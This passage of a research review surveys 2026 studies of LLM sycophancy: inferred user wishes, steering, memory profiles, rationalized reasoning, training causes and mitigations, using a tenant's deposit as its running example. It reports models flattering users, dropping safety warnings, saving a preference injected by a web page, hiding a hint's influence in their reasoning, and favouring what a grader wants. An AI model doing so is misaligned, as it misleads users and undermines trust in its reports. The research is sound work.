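In the data-analysis experiments, the prompt told an agent what to believe or which result to look for. Users are rarely that direct. If the tenant mentions only that money is tight this month, her hope of getting her deposit back can affect a model's answer only if the model infers it. Researchers have studied such inferences by asking models to state them, by looking for them in models' internal activity, and by changing what a model has stored about the user.

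### Asking a model what the user wants

In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models reassure people because they assume that people want reassurance. In the first step of their method, Verbalized Assumptions, they ask the model to list its three most likely "mental models" of the user, with a probability for each, before it replies to a message. When someone asked whether it was wrong to ignore reserved parking signs at supermarkets, GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.3 that the user suspected they were in the wrong but wanted reassurance. For personal questions, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in these lists.

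Such lists are hard to compare, so in a second version the model gives nine scores between 0 and 1. Five are for kinds of support people seek, taken from psychological research: emotional support, companionship, a sense of belonging, information and guidance, and practical help. The other four are for whether the user wants validation, is right, knows more about the situation than the model, and wants an objective view.

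None of the nine measures captures which answer the user hopes for. A tenant who wants her deposit back and a tenant who now wants to stay in the flat could get the same scores on all nine, even though they hope for opposite answers about the notice.

Cheng and colleagues rated each reply from 1 to 5 on scales adapted from ELEPHANT, an earlier benchmark with the same lead author. The more a model assumed a user needed emotional support, the more its reply validated the user's feelings, with an average correlation of 0.62. The more it assumed the user was right, the more it accepted the user's framing of the problem, with a correlation of 0.47.

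The second correlation is more relevant to missing facts, because accepting a user's framing may include treating an unconfirmed premise as true. But the models wrote each reply right after the scores, in the same output, so the scores themselves could have influenced the replies. Asking for the scores also made some replies more sycophantic.

### Finding and changing an internal direction

As a model processes a message, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are its activations. To look for assumptions there, Cheng and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole message and trained a *linear probe*, a simple formula that predicts one of the nine scores from them:

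predicted score = v · h + b

Here h is the averaged list of activations, b is a constant, and v holds the probe's weight for each number in h. Because v has as many entries as h, it also describes a direction, and moving the activations in that direction raises the predicted score.

The probes worked fairly well on messages they had not seen. For the larger of two Llama models, the probes ranked a high-scoring message above a low-scoring one 81–85% of the time. This doesn't show that Llama itself makes the assumption, because many of the scores came from GPT-4o or Gemini. A probe that predicts Gemini's scores from Llama's activations may only be detecting features that both models respond to, such as emotional language.

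The researchers therefore tested whether the direction affects what Llama writes. While the model generated a reply, they added a multiple of v to its activations:

steered activations = h + α × v

In this formula h stands for the activations during generation. A positive α strengthens the assumption and a negative one weakens it. This is called steering, and it had different effects on different kinds of sycophancy:

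- **Emotional validation** rose when they strengthened the assumptions about emotional and social needs. It fell when they strengthened the assumptions that the user wanted information or practical help.
- **Acceptance of the user's framing** fell when they strengthened those same assumptions about information and practical help, but only slightly.
- **Vagueness** rose when they strengthened the assumption that the user wanted an objective view, although they had expected less sycophancy. They suggest that less objective replies are more opinionated and so more direct.

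The assumption that the user is right had a 0.47 correlation with accepting the framing, but strengthening that assumption reliably increased acceptance in only three of seven tests. The correlation may exist partly because a sensible account from the user leads a model both to rate the user as right and to accept the framing.

Steering also had weak and inconsistent effects on factual questions and on Cancer-Myth, the set of patients' questions with false premises. Cheng and colleagues suggest that steering can't supply medical knowledge that a model lacks. That explanation wouldn't apply to the tenant's case, because it takes no special knowledge to see that she hasn't given a date.

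The steering results are better evidence of a causal link than the correlations, but Cheng and colleagues do not claim to have found a single internal assumption that drives the replies. When they asked steered models to state their assumptions, the answers moved in the expected direction for 17 of 27 probes in the larger model and 15 of 36 in the smaller one. Steering can evidently change how a model writes without reliably changing what it reports about the user.

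### What people expect from an AI

Models that assume users want reassurance may be wrong about many of them. Cheng and colleagues showed people questions such as "This plan won't backfire, will it?" One group said what kind of support the asker was seeking. The other said what kind they would expect if they put the question to an AI system. The first group answered reassurance or emotional support 94% of the time, compared with 58% for the second. For posts from "Am I the Asshole?", the figures were 68% and 54%. The remaining answers were objective information or advice.

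One group answered a question about what somebody else was seeking and the other about what they themselves would expect, which could account for some of the gap. But the researchers found a similar pattern in a closer comparison, when they asked other people to judge the author's intentions in either "a message" or "a user message to an AI". They think models reproduce the habits of human conversation because they learned from it. The survey is consistent with that explanation but doesn't test it.

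People may also expect one thing and hope for another. The tenant can expect an objective answer from an AI and still hope for a yes. The more objective she thinks the model is, the more she may trust a favourable answer that it guessed.

### A model that distrusts its users

A model can recognise that a user wants reassurance without giving it. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) changed a model's general expectations of people by training copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on four sets of invented articles, reports and forum threads about how people use AI. The sets described the same tasks but gave users different motives: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing their own legitimate goals, or just getting the task done. They then gave each copy 300 requests for advice and had it score four of the nine assumptions before replying.

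The copy trained on stories of exploitation was more likely than the others to assume that users wanted validation rather than an objective view. Yet it was the least sycophantic, with the lowest ratings for emotional validation, vagueness and acceptance of the user's framing. For example, one user didn't feel like helping their husband negotiate the price of a car repair. The original model described the user as feeling unappreciated and wanting more balance in the relationship, while the copy trained on exploitation stories described them as using the repair "as a tool for emotional leverage".

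Kumar and colleagues also checked whether a model's stated beliefs predicted how much its reply validated the user:

| Model | Correlation between stated belief and validation |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.31 |
| Trained on users who help others | 0.15 |
| Trained on users who pursue their own goals | 0.34 |
| Trained on users who want the task done | 0.35 |
| Trained on users who exploit others | −0.02 |

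The link disappeared in the distrustful copy, where the correlation fell within the range that chance alone would usually give with 300 requests (about −0.11 to 0.11). In that copy, the belief that the user was right predicted validation instead (0.35, compared with 0.28 in the original model). These figures don't contradict the earlier study's correlation of 0.62, which involved an assumed need for emotional support, because that was not among the four beliefs the copies scored.

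The training also raised the copy's scores on tests of narcissism and psychopathy and lowered its ratings for alignment, so the copy may have been less sycophantic because it was less friendly in general. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can recognise what a user wants without slanting its answer to suit. If the tenant says what she hopes, a distrustful model might suspect that she is leaving out something awkward and assume more often that the notice was invalid. A test should therefore allow for a shift away from what the user hopes as well as towards it.

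### Memory and earlier conversations as preference cues

A user who states no preference in a message may have revealed one earlier. Many chatbots keep notes about their users or can draw on previous conversations, so a request that looks neutral may reach the model with a lot of information about the person who sent it.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of ordinary chats from 38 students in the United States, who sent an average of 90 messages each. They then asked five models about ten personal conflicts in which Reddit readers had blamed the narrator. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done something wrong. The models saw the conflict alone, after a student's chats, or with a memory profile that summarised those chats. The last two columns show estimated changes in percentage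 points:

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | With the student's chats | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No clear change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No clear change | No clear change |

Tests that use a blank conversation could therefore miss much of the sycophancy that users of some models encounter. But little of this increase seems to be a response to what a particular student wanted. The memory profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues think such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. Unrelated chats with no personal details also raised the rate of sycophancy, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The rate didn't clearly depend on how accurately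 a model had inferred a student's personality, though the researchers measured this in only two models.

Political questions gave a different result. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained one policy the US government could adopt on topics such as taxes, and students rated how closely the explanation matched their own views. Giving the models the students' earlier chats made no clear difference to the match on average. When a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, the match was a quarter to a half of a point closer on a four-point scale than when it had inferred nothing.

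In that case, what the model inferred does seem to have mattered. But the request left the choice of policy open, and choosing one the user would like is not a factual mistake, so it is more like writing the tenant a friendly letter than inventing the date of her notice.

#### A stored preference for short answers

A user's preference about style can change which facts an answer includes. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) wrote 100 everyday questions with the help of a language model and varied only the answering model's stored notes about the user. In one question, a user with a petrol generator and an attached garage asks where to put the generator to keep it out of the rain. A safe answer has to warn about carbon monoxide. When the notes included a preference for very short answers without warnings, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite left out the warning and replied "Under an eave or awning."

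Even the milder note "prefers short, simple answers" made all five models leave out important information more often. The share of answers lacking at least one critical item rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Depending on the model, 78% to 96% of these incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

Differences in answer length accounted for most of the effect. Across models, a stored cue made answers 14 percentage points more likely to lack a critical item, but only 3 points more likely when Cahyono compared answers of the same length. The study also doesn't show that users made worse decisions as a result. When another language model played the user and made a plan from each reply, its plans were about as safe with the stored cue as with neutral memory. But a model can fill in a missing warning from its own knowledge, which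 a person may not be able to do.

The model's memory included the garage, so the generator question wasn't missing a fact. The note was also about style, not which answer the user hoped for. But the two kinds of preference could combine. A full reply to the tenant would cover both valid and invalid notice. If a stored note leads the model to give only one of those cases, her hope could influence which one it keeps. Cahyono didn't test this.

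Stored preferences can also be wrong. When a user mentioned being anxious and bad with numbers in a chat about something like tidying a garage, models usually recorded this as a general trait. Four of the five models then left out critical items more often in later answers on unrelated subjects, but chats without the remark had a similar effect in all of them except DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Some preferences that models save don't come from the user. When a web page included a line telling AI assistants that the user wanted short answers without warnings, Gemini and DeepSeek always saved this as the user's own preference. On questions that depend on the user's priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy, Gemini then chose for the user without explaining the trade-off in 80% of answers, and DeepSeek did so in 95%. Both almost never did this when the memory was neutral. Claude Haiku 5.5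 never saved the line, and neither its answers nor GPT-6 Luna's changed.

### What written reasoning shows and hides

DeepSeek's written reasoning sometimes showed the influence of its memory. When the memory described the user as anxious, 61–78% of the reasoning texts included a decision to leave out specific information for the user's sake, compared with 1% when the memory was neutral. Models' outputs don't always show what influenced them.

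In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's suggestion, an earlier answer that the prompt attributed to the model, or a tag that marked one option as correct. If a model switched to the hinted option, they called its reasoning "motivated". They excluded cases where the reasoning mentioned the hint, so the remaining explanations read as if the model had reached the answer independently.

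They then trained probes on the models' activations just before the first word of reasoning. Given one question where the model would switch its answer and one where it wouldn't, the probes scored the first higher 65–82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a narrower test, the probes had to distinguish models that switched to the hinted answer from models that would have given it anyway. These probes did about as well as GPT-5 nano, which could read the whole explanation, and probes trained on activations from the end of the reasoning did better.

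A probe could predict a switch early on by detecting that the model is unsure of its answer, or that the hint conflicts with the answer it would otherwise give, rather than by detecting an inclination to agree. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open what the probes detect and whether it causes the switch.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* that asking a model to reason before answering makes it less likely to adopt a suggested opinion in most cases, even if it often settles on an answer before it starts to reason. They gave six older models about 6,000 questions, adding an opinion from the user or a professor in some versions. On factual questions that Qwen 2.5 7B got right when nobody gave an opinion, it adopted a user's wrong suggestion 38% of the time when it answered directly and 8% of the time when it reasoned first. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet,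 however, the rate rose from 8% to 17% when it reasoned first.

All six models were easier to sway on questions they had initially got wrong, and they adopted the suggested answer more often when a question had no single right answer. Feng and colleagues take the first result as a sign that models give way more easily when they are less confident. This fits Seo and colleagues' finding that opinions have the most influence on the hardest questions.

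When reasoning moved a model towards the suggested answer, it often contained contradictions, calculation errors or invented facts. On questions without a right answer, it tended to ignore the arguments for the other side. A reader might not notice, because the reasoning's length, vocabulary and tone were much the same as usual. In the tenant's case, a model could favour her using only plausible statements, by reasoning that someone who quotes her contract has probably followed it and not mentioning that "told" may mean a conversation.

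The two studies seem to disagree about when a model settles on an answer. Feng and colleagues estimated which answer their three open models favoured at successive points in the reasoning, and concluded that the leaning develops during the reasoning rather than being fixed at the start. But at least one of those models already leaned towards the suggested answer before it had written anything. And the probes were right only 65–82% of the time, so models may often change their answer while reasoning. Both sets of results would make sense if models often start with a leaning that their reasoning can strengthen or reverse.

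### From an inferred wish to a belief about the missing fact

| Work | Missing fact | Sign of what the user wants | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | In some personal questions | Needs that the model infers from the message | Weaker and stronger versions of the same assumption |
| Kumar and colleagues | In some personal questions | Needs that the model infers from the message | The original model and differently trained copies |
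| Jain and colleagues | The other person's side of a conflict | Earlier chats or a memory profile | No context, and unrelated chats |
| Cahyono | No, the model has the relevant facts | A stored preference about style | The same memory without the preference |
| Mirtaheri and Belkin | No | None, only a hint at the answer | The same question without the hint |
| Feng and colleagues | No, though some questions have no right answer | An opinion about the answer | The same question without the opinion |

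None of these studies traces a user's wish all the way to a model's assumption about a missing fact. The model would have to infer which answer the user hopes for, and that hope would then have to change either its estimate of the fact or only what it writes. There is reasonably good evidence that models infer users' wishes, at least general ones such as a wish for reassurance, and good evidence that these wishes affect the tone and completeness of answers. But the studies don't measure what the model believes about the fact itself.

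Data from Cheng and colleagues show that a model's score for the user wanting validation can't stand in for its score for the user being right. The team wrote 48 pairs of questions, each pair on the same topic, with one question seeking reassurance and the other seeking information. In one pair, the user either says "This headache is probably nothing, right?" and adds that they don't want it to be something bad, or asks which symptoms distinguish harmless headaches from worrying ones. The cause of the headache is unknown in both versions, but only the first expresses a hope. Across all pairs, the models' average score for wanting validation was 0.83 for the reassurance-seeking questions and 0.34 for the information-seeking ones. Their average score for the user being right was 0.49 for both.

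So the models inferred the wish but, on average, did not judge the user any more likely to be right. This is only a hint, because a user who asks for a list of symptoms has made no claim to be right or wrong about. The researchers also used these pairs to study expectations, not to compare the models' answers. And the score for being right doesn't measure the probability that the headache is harmless.

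Researchers could measure the missing step by asking a model, in separate conversations, which answer the tenant hopes for, how likely it is that her notice was valid, and what she should do. If reversing her hope changed the advice but not the probability, the model would resemble the people in the card experiments, who judge the odds realistically but still guess the card they want. Researchers could also train a probe to detect whether a user hopes for yes or no, using questions on many other subjects so that it doesn't just learn to recognise words like "deposit". If steering the model along the probe's direction changed its probability estimate when the prompt left out the details of the notice, but not when it stated them, that would suggest that the hope a model infers affects its belief about the missing fact.

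## Training and prompting studies: where the bias comes from and what reduces it

The usual explanation for why models lean towards the answers users want is that the people who rate replies during training prefer agreement, and models learn from their choices. Studies from 2026 suggest that raters are only part of the cause.

### The older explanation

Developers typically train an assistant in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example replies. In preference training, it learns from people's choices between pairs of replies, often through a *preference model* that scores new replies by predicting which ones people would choose.

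Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. In one test, users asked for feedback on an argument, a poem or a maths solution and said that they really liked or really disliked it. Compared with when users gave no opinion, the assistants' comments were more positive when users said they liked the text and more negative when they said they disliked it. The test is unusual in having both opposing preferences and a neutral control. But no fact was missing, since the text was in the prompt, and an assistant could have taken the user's liking as evidence of quality.

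"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of raters' choices. GPT-4 labelled the replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices when the others stayed the same. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was one of the best predictors of which reply raters chose. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

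Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. The endorsements had an advantage, because the researchers had used a preference model to pick each one from 4,096 drafts. Human raters sometimes chose the endorsements too, but they weren't the users who held the misconceptions, so their mistakes show that a persuasive falsehood can fool a rater, not that raters enjoy being agreed with.

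Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, which trains the model to produce replies that score well. But the model was already sycophantic when this stage began, so Sharma and colleagues thought earlier training probably contributed too.

### What raters' choices reward

In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues analyzed HH-RLHF again, along with two other datasets of human preferences. They scored replies on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled raters from five countries.

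The HH-RLHF result is close to Sharma and colleagues' older one. Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time, while the older estimate implies that they would choose a reply that matches the user's views over an otherwise identical one at most about 56% of the time. The two teams differ mainly in how they interpret this preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that it is often strongest where agreement is deserved. In HH-RLHF, the gap in favor of agreement was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and 3.4 points for invalid claims about morality or relationships. In Chatbot Arena, however, it was 23.4 points for those invalid claims, so some raters seem to reward undeserved agreement.

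The category closest to the tenant's case covers claims about users' own actions and work that nobody could verify. The gap was 8.6 points in HH-RLHF, 7.9 in Chatbot Arena and −1.5 in Community Alignment. On the scale used, a clarifying question is less agreeable than accepting the claim, so raters in the first two collections slightly preferred replies that accepted what the user said. Training on these preferences might teach a model to accept "I gave proper notice" instead of asking for the date, but the team didn't test this. The category also doesn't cover a tenant who expresses only a hope, because there is no claim for the reply to accept.

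### AI judges and user profiles

Developers also use AI models as judges during training, and the judges' instructions can accidentally reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rules for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. They didn't mention sycophancy in the request, but the rule Claude wrote for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rules that either emphasised or suppressed each value.

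The copies trained to show these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the copies trained to suppress them and 37.9% for a copy trained with neutral rules. For all 20 values, the copy trained to show the value agreed inappropriately more often than the copy trained to suppress it, but the difference was small, and the team had picked values likely to produce it. For 20 values chosen at random, the difference was positive for some and negative for others.

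A description of the user made more difference. Across 14 models, adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Somebody else's profile had little effect, so the models weren't just reacting to the presence of a profile. They may have used the user's profile to infer what the user wanted to hear, or treated it as evidence, since a claim is more believable from someone whose background fits it.

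### Which stage of training matters most

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. They used three existing tests of whether a model gives way to objections, agrees with a user's opinions, and validates people who ask for advice. After supervised fine-tuning, every model scored at least 92% of what it scored after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. The average change across all nine was about 0.3 points.

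The 92% figure can understate the role of preference training, because it includes sycophancy the model already had before supervised fine-tuning. For example, Tülu 3 sided with the user's opinion 72.1% of the time after pretraining, 84.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 92.0% after preference training, so preference training accounts for more than a third of the rise. In OLMo 3, the biggest rise on the same test, 11.7 points, came from a later stage that rewarded correct answers to checkable problems and did not involve anyone's preferences.

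Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity associated with agreeing with the user, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. Fine-tuning and preference data scored about the same on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all fine-tuning datasets. These scores are associations and don't show what a model learned from the data. In all three cases, the replies that raters chose scored higher than those they rejected, which supports the older explanation.

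The biggest weakness in the argument against preferences as the cause of the bias is the source of the fine-tuning data. Larger models that had already been through preference training wrote much of it, so the small models could have learned raters' preferences by imitating those examples.

Neither 2026 study therefore rules out raters as a source of the bias, but they differ on the other sources. Bhattacharjee and colleagues emphasise AI judges and user profiles, while Yang and colleagues emphasise the example replies. Yang and colleagues' opinion test also counts any agreement with the user as sycophantic, whereas Bhattacharjee and colleagues count only unwarranted agreement.

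Older evidence also suggests that fine-tuning is a source of the bias. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that Google's PaLM models followed users' opinions more as model size increased and after instruction tuning, which uses examples to teach models to follow instructions.

Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to please its grader rather than its user. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions were more likely to do what they believed the grader wanted. Such a model might only assume that the tenant's notice was valid if it expected a grader to like that answer.

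### Training a model to sound warm

Supervised fine-tuning can increase sycophancy without any raters, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) show in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, the version of the warmth study described earlier that was published in *Nature*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their content, then trained five models to imitate the rewrites.

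The warm models made 6.8 percentage points more errors than the originals on plain questions, 11 points more when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 points more when the user also expressed an emotion. Most of the rise from 6.8 to 12.1 points came with the false belief.

Sadness had a larger effect when the user stated no belief. In that analysis, the difference between warm and original models was 7.4 points for the questions alone and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. These users hadn't suggested an answer, so the extra errors can't have come from agreeing with one. Warmth training seems to make models less accurate in general with sad users, as well as more willing to confirm what users believe.

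To check that the fine-tuning itself wasn't causing the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Instructing models to be warm had a similar effect to warmth training, but weaker and less consistent.

### Telling a model not to be sycophantic

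The simplest remedy is to tell the model to avoid the bias, but the results are erratic. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, the study of two-party disputes described earlier, found that telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favour the other party. The average shift against the user was 5.94 in log-odds, enough to turn a 95% probability into 5%. The same instruction barely affected Qwen2.5-7B, which still strongly favoured the user. Asking GPT-4.1 to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know, reduced its bias slightly without reversing it.

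A model that overcorrects like this might tell the hopeful tenant that her notice was invalid. That would be as much an assumption as the answer she wanted, and it could lead her to give up money she is owed.

Users can also signal that they would accept bad news. Without a profile, the models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested agreed inappropriately with 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to disagreement and 34.2% from users who didn't. But the messages differed in other ways, so adding "tell me if I'm wrong" might not have the same effect.

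### Rewording the user's message

Another approach is to remove the user's opinion before the model answers. For *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They rewrote each one as statements, beliefs and convictions on both sides, then gave all 440 versions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two AI judges scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

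Replies to questions scored close to zero. Statements produced higher scores, and "I believe" and "I am convinced" produced higher scores still. The researchers then tried several ways of reducing sycophancy in replies to statements. These are the reductions in the odds of a higher score, calculated from their estimates:

| Change | Reduction in odds |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to answer without being sycophantic | 46% |
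| Having the model reword the statement as a question, then answer it | 62% |
| Having one model reword the statement and another answer the question | 81% |

The last method probably works best because the model that answers never sees the user's opinion. But it needs an extra step, and the rewording can lose information or change what the user meant. Retelling the message in the third person, as in "the user believes", reduced the odds by only about 21%, compared with 50% for the plain instruction on the same kind of message. That fits the earlier finding that third-person retellings greatly reduced emotional validation but hardly changed whom models blamed.

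These scores can't measure overcorrection, where a model turns against the user, because the scale stops at zero, meaning no sycophancy. A neutral question also gives the model no opinion to agree with, so part of the difference between questions and statements may come from how the judges score. Dubois and colleagues didn't test whether rewording keeps answers accurate, and they warn that it could remove reassurance a user needs.

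For the tenant, rewording would turn "I'm sure I gave proper notice" into "Did I give proper notice?" This removes some pressure to agree, but it also discards her memory of giving notice, which is evidence. Rewording "I hope I get my deposit back" as "Will I get my deposit back?" leaves the hope easy to infer. Neither change supplies the missing date, so the model can still guess it.

### Considering the opposite suggestion

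Bhalla and Gligorić kept the user's opinion in the prompt and changed how the model reasoned about it. Their method shows a model ten worked examples, then has it answer five questions:

- What does the user suggest, and what do I think?
- What would the answer be if the user had suggested the opposite?
- What does general knowledge support?
- What would I answer if I ignored the user's assumption?
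- What is my final answer?

They tested this on contested yes-or-no questions with SWAY, their measure of how much more often a model gives an answer when the user favours it. When users sounded certain, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40, which means it gave an answer about 25 times as often when the user favoured it, to 0.02, which means it gave the answer about equally often either way. Llama 4 Scout's score also fell almost to zero, although a plain instruction not to be sycophantic had made it worse. Gemma 3 4B was the hardest to correct.

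Claude Haiku 4.5 already leaned against users, and the method made this worse overall, moving its average score from −0.06 to about −0.23. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also ended slightly below zero. Bhalla and Gligorić report that models still responded to genuine evidence after the change. The main drawback is longer prompts and answers, since each prompt includes ten examples and each answer needs five steps.

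This method could reduce the influence of the tenant's hope by making the model consider what it would say if she wanted to stay in the flat. But the model still answers yes or no, so it could tell every user that the notice was valid, inventing that fact each time, and still get a perfect bias score of zero.

### Training for consistent probabilities

Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B in two ways. For BayesSFT, they picked 600 cases in which the model's probability, with no opinion stated, came closest to the one Bayes' rule gives. They then trained the model to give the same probability when the user or a third party stated an opinion. For BayesDPO, they showed it pairs of probabilities and trained it to prefer the one closer to Bayes' rule.

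The table shows where the average shift would take a model that starts at 50%. The last two columns come from asking each question five times.

| Version | Third party's opinion | User's opinion | Third party's, five samples | User's, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 76% | 54% | 62% |
| BayesSFT | 66% | 68% | 64% | 68% |
| BayesDPO | 57% | 67% | 54% | 59% |

BayesSFT nearly removed the extra weight that the model gave to the user, but largely by making it follow third parties more. With five samples, the user's opinion moved the model further than it had before training. BayesDPO reduced the effect of the user's opinion under both methods, though the change was smaller. Neither version was biased against the user on average.

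They trained only this one very small model and measured its probabilities, not its advice. They also tried calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities afterwards to fit known outcomes. It reduced the average error but left the shift towards the user almost unchanged. This was nearly inevitable, because the method adds the same amount to the log-odds with and without the user's opinion, so the difference between them stays the same.

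The training could be adapted to users' hopes by teaching a model to give the same probability that notice was valid whether the tenant wants her deposit or wants to stay. Its written advice might still favour the tenant who wants the deposit. Steering the model's assumptions about the user, described in the previous section, also does not settle how the model handles the missing date.

Training to reduce sycophancy can leave out the cases that matter here, in which the model lacks a fact it needs. The 2023 synthetic-data study trained models on examples in which a claim's truth didn't depend on the user's opinion, and this worked best after the researchers removed claims that the model couldn't judge. That makes sense if the aim is to stop a model from abandoning correct answers. But the date the tenant gave notice is missing, so she needs the model to say that it can't answer yet.

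| Work | Missing fact | Sign of what the user wants | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, feedback test | No, the text is in the prompt | The user likes or dislikes the text | No opinion |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, profile test | For some claims | A stated claim and a profile | No profile, or another person's |
| Yang and colleagues | In part, where the user tells one side of a conflict | Opinions, objections and personal accounts | Earlier versions of the same model |
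| Ibrahim and colleagues | No | A false belief, sometimes with an emotion | The question alone, and the original model |
| Dubois and colleagues | No particular fact | A statement or belief | The same content as a question |

### Asking for the missing fact

A model can avoid the problem by asking the tenant, "Did you give notice in writing, and on what date?" Her answer would supply both missing facts, so her hope could then influence only how the model reads her reply.

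Asking the user for a missing fact adds a turn to the conversation, or more if the model asks badly. In the experiment by Dutta and colleagues, GPT-5.4 made fewer wrong assumptions when told to ask, but it repeated its questions. Asking also fails when the user can't find out the answer, as with a question about a friend who has stopped replying.

Asking the user for missing facts can also introduce bias. A model that has learned to distrust hopeful users might ask the tenant for proof of her notice but accept a law student's account of the same case without proof. It might also ask the tenant leading questions. A test of this remedy should measure whether the frequency and wording of a model's questions change with what the user hopes.

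### Answering for each case

The model could also give an answer that covers both possibilities:

> If you gave written notice at least 30 days before you left, you should get the full deposit back. If you only told your landlord in person, or gave written notice later than that, he may have grounds to keep some or all of it.

This reply assumes nothing about the notice. The model could give the same reply to the tenant, her landlord's lawyer or a student, changing only "you" where necessary. If it did so every time, its directional shift would be zero. The tenant also learns which fact matters and can use the answer right away if she knows the date.

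The notice was either written or not, and either early enough or not, which makes four combinations. Three of them lead to the same advice, so the reply needs only two cases. The length of a good answer therefore depends on how many different pieces of advice there are, not on how many facts are missing.

Suppose the deposit also depends on unpaid rent, damage and missing keys. Five yes-or-no facts give 32 combinations, but the answer can still be short if each problem only lets the landlord deduct its own cost. The model can then list the possible deductions separately, and the tenant can ignore those that don't apply.

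Answers become too long when the facts affect one another. If the tenant hasn't said which country she lives in, the answer could change whether spoken notice counts, how much notice she needed, and who has to prove she gave it. A reply that covered every country would be useless to her. The model should ask for the country first, because she can easily answer and that rules out most of the cases, and then cover the few that remain. It could do both in one message by giving the short answer above and asking where she lives in case local law differs.

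Some documents need a single version of events. If the tenant asks for a letter requesting her deposit, the model can write "I gave written notice on [date]" and tell her to send the letter only if that sentence is true. Similarly, when the missing piece in a data analysis is a choice of method, the model can report how the result varies across reasonable methods, perhaps with an m-value for the chosen one.

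A reply can cover both cases and still be unbalanced. The model could describe the outcome the tenant wants in three encouraging paragraphs and mention the other in half a sentence. As the experiment with buried corrections showed, readers can easily miss an objection in a long reply. The model could also overcorrect by dwelling on everything that might have gone wrong with her notice. Graders would need to check that both cases are there and compare their order, length and tone.

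The tenant may also fill in the missing fact herself. People tend to judge ambiguous things in their own favour, so if the reply gives the condition only as "valid notice", she may decide that a text message sent three weeks ahead was close enough. The model can make this harder by stating the condition in terms she can check, such as "a letter or email that your landlord received by 1 May, if you left on 31 May". If the law is unclear about whether a text message counts as written notice, the reply should include that.
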